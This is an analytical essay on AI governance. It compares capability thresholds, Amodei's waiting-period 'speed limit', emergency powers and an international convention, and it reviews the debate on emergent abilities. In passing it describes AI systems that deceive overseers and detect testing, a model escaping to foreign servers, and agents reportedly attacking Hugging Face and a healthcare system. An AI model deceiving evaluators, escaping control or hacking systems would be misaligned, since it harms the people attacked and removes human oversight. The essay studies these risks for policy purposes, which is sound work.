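Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, propose two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. They say there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

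The requirement for safeguards is an if-then commitment, while the limit on how capable AI can be relative to people is more like a ban with an adjustable threshold. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably did what people wanted, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. It could rise as safety techniques improve and as "human capabilities grow". That phrase needs a definition because people can do more with each new generation of AI tools. If those gains count as human capabilities, every new model would help to raise the limit on its successors.

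At the first threshold, OpenAI would ask mainly about monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because other safeguards depend on it. A developer who cannot see what a model is doing will struggle to tell whether it is getting round its restrictions.

OpenAI would measure capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Its post names no cut-off and no body to confirm when a system has reached it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post also does not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority, modelled on the International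 Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any project above a certain capability. It also suggested a yearly limit on how fast frontier capability could grow. Altman described the new proposal as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Amodei's essay is closer to a draft law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises before attacking them:

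1. *Risk assessment.* A developer assesses the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed private organisations test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable.
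3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
4. *A speed limit.* For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones.
5. *Pacing.* An agency sets capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

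Amodei suggests CAISI, an AI safety body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the agency for the fifth principle. It could act without having to show that a model posed an imminent danger. Amodei's proposal has most of what OpenAI's lacks: a body to confirm that a threshold has been crossed, a consequence and an end condition. The agency would choose the indicator and the cut-off. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power, which would restrict a developer with excellent safeguards as much as one with none.

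He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm even when they followed the rules. He considers voluntary commitments insufficient because a single company that backs out can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the most original part of the plan because it would restrain recursive self-improvement without anyone having to say when full self-improvement had begun. That moment would be hard to identify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said that this had not happened yet. By September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen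 across the industry. In November, he described it as a spectrum, with full self-improvement only at the far end.

A waiting period applies wherever a company is on the spectrum. Suppose a developer finishes a new model on 1 March, and the wait is 60 days. During that time, the developer may sell the model, study it and use it for work on safety and security. It may also keep using its older models for research. But it may not use the new model to help build a more capable one until 30 April, which gives people two months to find out what the new model does.

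The wait limits how fast self-improvement can compound. If each model must wait *W* days before it helps to build the next, a chain of such models can grow by at most about 365/*W* models a year, however quickly the AI works. A 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait allows four. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. But the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the one before, so a few very large steps could still be dangerous. That is presumably one reason Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially and also wants thresholds.

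Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. By the same formula, a 14-day wait allows 26 links a year, which is hardly a limit while new generations take months to build.

The rule avoids one definition but needs several others. The hardest term to define is "advances the frontier", and "significantly greater capabilities", in Amodei's legal version, is hard to define for the same reason. If the frontier is the best model in the industry, a company slightly behind the leader would never advance it, and could let its models improve one another without any wait. If the frontier is each company's own best model, every company has to wait, but a company could avoid the rule by improving in small steps. Ten updates of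 3% each would compound to a 34% improvement, though perhaps none would be significant by itself. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

It would also have to say when training ends. Developers often train a model in stages, and if the 60 days began after the first stage, they might run out before the model was ready to use. The exemption for safety work would require distinguishing safety research from capability research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as which. The two overlap a good deal. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

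Mistakes about these definitions would at least do little harm to developers, who would lose only one use of a model for two or three months.

### Whether this would slow AI enough

Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Common Dreams (2026) reports a narrower criticism from Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI. He thinks the waiting periods would still let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

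Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimated how much time the 14-day wait would gain. He assumed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, which he considers an optimistic guess, and that nothing else advanced during each wait. The total gain would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days.

The same calculation for the legal version gives 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Amodei says a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so on these assumptions the plan is much stronger as a law than as Anthropic's own policy. But the assumptions are generous, because older models and human researchers would keep working during each wait, and the real delay would be shorter.

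Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait now, whatever its competitors do. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a full stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes developers can do this safely nor how he would discover that he was wrong. This is a serious gap because thresholds depend on someone being willing to say that the safeguards for the next one are not good enough.

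Amodei's worry about authoritarian states also applies, to some extent, to his own plan. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so delays totalling a year could use up their lead. He hopes to preserve it by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. Hot Air doubts that this would work, and notes that one index puts a Chinese model released in November only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

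Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reject judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, successive thresholds could be worse than no rule, since approval would reassure people without making them safer. They seem too pessimistic about some risks, because an evaluator can learn a good deal about whether a model helps novices with biology, or whether a filter prevents that help. Their argument is stronger for loss of control, where a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

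An agency could respond by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that an inconclusive test blocked the model. OpenAI's language about "demonstrating" safeguards suggests this approach. But if the standard of proof were strict enough, developers might be unable to meet it for any very capable model. The rule would then work much like a ban that better evidence could lift.

### Whether the plan serves Anthropic

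Other critics think the proposals would mainly benefit the companies that made them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed in September that Anthropic's chief executive wanted to set the pace of a race his company was winning. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

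Anthropic's delay to its next model has attracted similar suspicion. The company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It says it wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also says that no safety incident prompted the decision and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that in the meantime the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

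Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in an October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the filing listed the delay among the risks to the business, and Anthropic presented it as an example for legislators only after the shares were trading. The delay is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will accept some cost for safety, but weak evidence of what it would do if the cost were much higher.

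How much the speed limit would favour Anthropic depends on the definition of the frontier. If only the industry's best model has to wait, the rule holds back the leading company, which is Anthropic if Karpf is right. If every company waits equally long after each advance, the leader stays in front.

The strongest evidence for the critics is a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for an agency that could block a model before any danger was imminent. The bill also applied more broadly than his essay suggests. It defined frontier models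 as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use, according to Hot Air, so it could have covered many companies far from the frontier.

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He says that the October bill is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, and that it did not attempt what the essay describes. Amodei has said that getting as many of the five principles as possible into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and let Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

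## The case for an emergency declared by officials on the evidence

A ban and a series of thresholds both require someone to decide in advance which AI capabilities matter. Some researchers and lawyers would put off that decision until there is better evidence. They want governments to prepare plans, staff and legal powers now, and to let an accountable official decide when to use them. Governments already handle many disasters this way. For example, a governor can declare an emergency as a hurricane approaches, without waiting for the wind to reach a speed set in law years earlier.

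### Why judgement might work better than a fixed line

The main reason to prefer officials' judgement is that people are bad at predicting which capability will cause trouble first. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, note that Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. If Congress had acted on his warning, it would probably have written a threshold about biology. That threshold would not have covered the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but an official with authority over serious AI threats in general could have responded.

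A government can expect the right kind of disaster and still prepare for it badly. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this omission made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. A list of AI thresholds could fail in the same way if it identified the right danger but relied on the wrong warning sign.

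Officials can also combine pieces of evidence that would each be inconclusive alone. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose previous generation of AI made its research two to three times as fast. (METR's November estimate for Anthropic was not far below that, at nearly twice as fast.) Early estimates suggest that the company's new model makes research ten times as fast. Tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and that it can tell when it is being tested. A few employees are frightened but do not know whom to contact. Yet the model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and the evaluators do not think they could tell if it were lying.

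A trigger that required proof of reliable deception would not fire here, because the model has only come close to that in tests and may be hiding the rest of its ability. A competent official who knew this would probably want to intervene.

A fixed line is also easier to game. If special rules begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a company can stop its training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴. It cannot do the same with a decision that depends on everything an official knows about the model. But the company also cannot predict that decision, so it might delay harmless work or focus on staying on good terms with the official.

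### Preparing before anyone knows the threat

An official needs good information to decide whether to declare an emergency, and trained people to carry out the decision. Wasil and colleagues examined three possible emergencies: a loss of control over an AI system, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the US federal government would find out and what it could do.

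They recommend regular government interviews with employees of frontier companies, auditors based inside those companies, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and agencies would practise their response in drills. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do much the same work as the auditors. The frightened employees in the imagined company could have called such a hotline.

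Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to choose what to prepare when nobody knows which threat is likely. Confusingly, the capabilities in their "capability-based planning" belong to governments, not to AI systems. An example would be the ability to shut down a model that had copied itself to rented computers. Their method has three steps:

1. Planners collect crises that differ as much as possible, instead of the most likely ones. The crises fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, planners pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit every combination. That gives 2³ = 8 scenarios.
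2. They rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
3. They choose a decision rule. A government might prepare whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring, or whatever is irreplaceable in the worst ones.

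In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Governments could rarely have used them in time unless they had prepared, and existing institutions seemed less ready for a loss of control than for biological or cyber threats. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 could ruin the response.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis. Containing AI systems already in use then qualified in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

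The researchers did the ratings themselves, at most twice for each capability, and they call the numbers illustrative. The ratings are weak evidence about which powers matter most, but they give some support to the more modest conclusion that a government can start preparing before it has agreed on how likely each threat is or where any threshold lies.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a legal argument that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend very heavily on becoming able to regulate later. (Winter directs LawAI. Bullock, who also works there, is the critic who doubts that Anthropic will support the bill Amodei describes.) They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that competent institutions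 take years to build.

In a shorter web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government tests before release, and definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Their definition of transformative AI is essentially Karnofsky's, which a court could hardly apply. This matters little here because they use the definition only to explain why governments should prepare, not to bring any power into force.

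The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is cited as a warning against early rules because it dealt with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. But some early rules last, such as the Warnock committee's 14-day limit on embryo research.

Winter and Bullock also argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its budget would be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of helping. This is persuasive for spending on staff and testing, but less so for new legal powers, because officials can misuse them and Winter and Bullock treat lost innovation as the only serious harm. They also want governments to regulate if it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but by then it may be too late for any power to work.

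Many people who favour preparation also want some triggers. Wasil and colleagues suggest "red-lines" that would activate response plans. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends contingency powers that begin automatically under conditions set in advance, subject to judicial limits. It also wants diplomats to draft agreements before a crisis, as they did with a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, drafted years before countries adopted it in 2016. Zhang and colleagues would use capability tests in the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and early warning, which come before response and recovery.

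This is less inconsistent than it looks. A trigger for opening a plan and calling in experts can be crude, because a false alarm wastes only a few days' work, but one that lets a minister close a company has to be much more reliable.

### An international convention that experts would call

MacAskill (2026) proposes an international version in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, perhaps over a few months or years.

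A panel of leading experts would decide when this period had begun. Their guidelines might include AI benchmarks, investment in AI and wider economic data, but no score would bind them. Their decision would be final, whereas the World Health Organization's emergency committee only advises. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month after the panel's decision and to host a convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

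The panel would have to choose its moment well. If it waited too long, AI might already be dangerous, or one country might be so far ahead that the others had no bargaining power. If it acted too soon, politicians might not yet believe that an explosion was near, and AI might not be good enough to help the delegates think through the issues.

MacAskill accepts that AI progress would speed up gradually. The panel's announcement would turn this gradual process into a single event, which he considers an advantage because politicians and campaigners can act on an event more easily. The experts would therefore be choosing a useful date more than discovering one. That makes their task easier, but opponents could fairly call any date arbitrary.

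The plan would work only within a range of takeoff speeds. If AI took off in days or weeks, the delegates might arrive too late, although MacAskill suggests that the pause could start as soon as the panel decided. If it took off slowly, ordinary politics could deal with it. The leading country would also need to be more than a month ahead, or it could lose its lead during the pause. MacAskill expects to avoid both problems, but he calls the note work in progress and accepts that the plan could fail.

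A month is also very little time to write treaties on so many subjects. MacAskill hopes that governments would do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, and that they could extend the convention. A commenter on the note worried that someone might declare an explosion because AI had met a benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. Unlike an automatic trigger, the panel could overrule a misleading benchmark, but experts under pressure could make the same mistake.

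### What existing emergency law allows

Officials already have broad powers they could try to use in an AI emergency. The table covers three American statutes and one British one. None of them requires anyone to find that AI has reached a particular capability.

| | National Emergencies Act (US, 1976) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) |
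|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What officials need before they act** | A declaration by the president, who must name the statutes he will use | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | For priority orders, a presidential judgement that they are necessary for national defence | An emergency that has occurred or is about to, and an urgent need for new rules |
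| **Possible use against an AI developer** | None by itself | Block dealings that involve foreign customers, investors or suppliers | Put government orders first; demand information | Prohibit activities; confiscate property |
| **How the power ends** | After a year unless the president renews it, or earlier if he or Congress ends it | Normally with the declared emergency | Most of the Act expires unless Congress extends it | After 30 days, or sooner without Parliament's approval |

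The National Emergencies Act mainly sets a procedure. It does not define a national emergency, so the president largely decides what counts as one. Declaring AI an emergency would not give him any power over a company unless he also named a statute that grants that power. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

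The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives presidents real powers. President Biden used it in 2023 to declare an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and to restrict American investment there. He did not have to show that any Chinese model had crossed a threshold. President Trump invoked the act over the electricity grid on 26 August 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

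The Act is a poor fit for an American company whose own model is the danger, because much of the threat must come from abroad. The president could probably stop the company from selling access to customers in a hostile country. He would have a weaker case for stopping a training run in Texas, though government lawyers might argue that the company's foreign shareholders or suppliers brought it within the Act. The Act also exempts information. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and an AI developer could claim it for a chatbot's answers.

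A president can issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that presidents have used the Act for medical supplies, electricity and baby formula. Biden also invoked it in 2023 to make AI developers share safety test results, under an order that Trump later repealed. In an AI emergency, a president could use it to demand such results again, and perhaps to require a data centre to run the government's defensive work before a developer's training. The Act would be harder to use to stop a model altogether, because its main purpose is to get companies to supply things.

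In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to gain unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* adds that the law does not typically let the government seize companies or dictate every aspect of a product's design. After Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. The case is a serious concern for anyone who wants to give officials broad discretion over AI, because the Pentagon was trying to use its powers to remove a developer's restrictions.

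The Civil Contingencies Act probably comes closest to giving the government power to stop an AI developer outright. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. In an emergency, the government can make temporary regulations with much the same force as an Act of Parliament if they are proportionate and existing law might be too slow.

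This definition depends on harm, but the harm need not have happened yet. If a London company found that its model had escaped to servers abroad and was preparing to shut down the electricity grid, a minister could reasonably call that an emergency before any power was lost. If the company announced only that its model had outperformed every human expert, the minister would have to explain what serious damage this threatened. Nobody knows how the courts would treat such a case. The government did not use these powers even for COVID-19, and relied on other legislation instead.

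American officials also have tools outside emergency law, such as export control orders. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all customers after one such order.

Officials can write their own capability thresholds. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) describes Trump's order of 2 June 2026. The order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and to use it to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily, so the direct consequences for them are slight. But outsiders cannot easily check a threshold based on classified tests. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for resting on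 broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

All these powers depend on someone being willing to use them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A statute that required action at a fixed threshold would at least create a duty that a court could enforce, whereas a court is very unlikely to order a president to declare an emergency that he does not believe in.

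### Why Sanders's speech had no legal effect

On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and demanded immediate action. Under the National Emergencies Act, only the president can declare a national emergency, so the speech was not a legal declaration, although Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* both reported it as a declaration. Trump's statement about the electricity grid took legal effect because he was president and invoked a statute. A senator's speech does not give any official a new power, however good its evidence.

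Sanders asked for legislation. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* quotes his hope of passing a law that "pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence". The New Republic's subheading says he called on Trump to act, but the passage quoted in the article is addressed to Congress. He said "Mr. President", but senators use that title for whoever is presiding over the chamber.

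The speech did include the kind of evidence an official would have to weigh. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a several-day outage in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He also cited the British prime minister's statement that November had more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He said the Australian prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent hacked into the country's healthcare system.

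These items vary widely in strength. The Australian case links a specific attack to a specific company's system. The count of cyberattacks shows a rise in misuse, but not that any model has become uncontrollable. The outages are weak evidence unless investigators can show that AI caused them. An official with an expert unit like the one Wasil and colleagues propose could investigate the cause before deciding whether to declare an emergency.

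### Objective triggers, narrow powers and expiry dates

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could lead officials to claim emergency powers before any emergency exists. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, while another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. Cato is mostly concerned about state governors. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

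Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration lasts no more than 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states also set limits. All of this happened after governors had used the powers, which Cato thinks made the reforms needlessly partisan. It wants states to set rules for AI before an emergency:

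- A governor could act only on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a laboratory's internal warning that nobody outside had examined.
- A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each emergency would have a fixed length, and a renewal would require new evidence and a new vote.
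- The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Cato answers the worry about speed by noting that a governor could still respond in the first hours of a crisis. The limits could also justify acting on weaker evidence. If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, then under the formula for setting a cut-off, officials should act when the probability of real danger is above 10%. If an early expiry date reduced the harm of a false alarm to a tenth, a miss would be 90 times as harmful, and the cut-off would fall to about 1.1%. It would fall less if a short emergency also prevented less of the harm from a real danger.

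The objective trigger is harder to defend. Cato's example, AI-based disruption of the power grid, is an incident rather than a capability, so the trigger would come too late for the disasters that supporters of a ban fear most. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues imagine, the evidence consists of a company's test results and its employees' concerns, and no outsider has yet been harmed.

Even a legal trigger as concrete as a blackout would need a definition. A criminal gang might use a chatbot to write a tenth of the code that disables a substation, and the legislature would have to say whether that made the attack "AI-based". If the legislature wanted the trigger to apply before anyone lost power, it would have to choose a capability, an indicator and a cut-off. Supporters of official judgement can fairly reply that this brings back the definition problem they were trying to avoid.

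A legislature could instead require an independent finding without defining exactly what it must show. A governor might need a technical body to certify that an AI system was likely to cause deaths or serious disruption within 90 days, and to publish its reasons as far as security allowed. "Likely" leaves room for judgement, so two such bodies could disagree about the same evidence. But the governor could not act on a hunch or on a company's word alone, and legislators could examine the body's reasons before they voted. This would keep most of what Cato wants, because its clearest examples, Michigan and Pennsylvania, concern how long an emergency can last rather than what evidence a governor needs to declare one.

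## The case that there is no threshold event, and the evidence on sudden steps

A law that takes effect at a capability threshold assumes that something important changes when AI reaches it. Some researchers doubt this, and expect AI to keep improving without passing any point at which a government suddenly needs new powers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case that there is no threshold event. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that they expect it to spread through society roughly as electricity and the internet did, and they accept that its effects could eventually be large. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses, legislators and safety researchers no reason to act differently.

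### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use soon helped to end a war. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to take effect.

Their example of the first problem is o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that some prominent commentators called AGI. Suppose a later model had the same design but always found the right web page and could download any program it needed. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it would satisfy several definitions of AGI. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. Two people could disagree about whether AGI had arrived because one was thinking about programming and the other about running a hotel.

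The second problem is adoption. Before AI changes the economy, companies have to build useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged below 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and respondents on average expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

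This is good evidence about the economy but much weaker evidence about attacks, because a company that sells AI needs customers who know how to use it and an attacker doesn't. If a new model could break into electricity companies, it would be dangerous on the day someone stole it, even if no business had adopted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this confuses capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, with power, which is how much it can change the world. They think a system's power depends on what people connect it to. They object that Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, since proving theorems is a capability but ordering materials and directing experiments require someone's permission. If people can withhold that permission at any level of capability, no level makes losing control inevitable. They also expect businesses to want oversight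 out of self-interest, with regulation strengthening that incentive.

The distinction is useful, but a capable system may take power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale when they attacked Hugging Face. Hacking is a capability, and one of its main uses is to get access without permission. The episode counts against the idea that designers can always decide how much power a system has, though it doesn't show that people will lose control altogether.

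Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because collecting data takes time, computing costs money and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong, that some sudden effects might follow, and that governments should have early warning. They add that a definition of AGI would not give that warning, since AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement. Their case against a threshold event therefore applies fully to a law triggered by AGI, but only partly to one triggered by automated AI research.

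### One system, six answers

A court deciding whether a system was AGI would have to choose what to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests that claim against five ways of measuring AGI, and against the view that the question has no yes-or-no answer.

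| Approach | What it counts | Is the system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of capability | How well, and how broadly, the system performs | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
| Psychological profile | The range of abilities of a well-educated adult | No, partly because long-term memory is poor |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently the system learns unfamiliar tasks | No |
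| Economic | Whether it replaces human labour | Unclear without evidence from workplaces |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because the term is too vague | Refuses to answer |

The individual verdicts may be out of date. Aguilera Briones relied on sources from 2024 and 2025. At that time, the best competition entry solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test skill acquisition, and models have since scored far higher on later versions. He also chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself.

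He thinks more evidence about AI will not settle the matter by itself, because "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description. Competent speakers can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether the word fits. Whoever chooses the definition also decides when a company may say it has succeeded, which affects share prices, contracts and regulation.

The disagreement would matter less if AI became good enough, because nearly everyone would call a system that did well on all five measures AGI. So the ambiguity may make the date of AGI uncertain by several years without making the term meaningless. That is still a serious defect in a law, since several years is much longer than the lead time anyone expects to have. But we can't infer from the term's vagueness whether the change it describes will be gradual.

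### How steady progress can look like a step

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins the attempt. If a system completes each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. The table also gives the result for 32 steps.

| Success at each step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 19% |
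| 99% | 82% | 72% |

To an evaluator who recorded only completed tasks, a system would appear to go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, even though its performance on each step had improved by a fairly ordinary amount. The formula is only a rough guide, because real systems can notice mistakes and try again, but it explains much of an old dispute about language models.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, a developer might get no warning.

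Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave credit only when every digit was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. They found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests came from two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

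Later researchers have supported part of each position. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities improved only after models reached a particular perplexity, even when the scoring gave partial credit. It seems that many of the jumps were predictable, but that scoring does not explain all of them.

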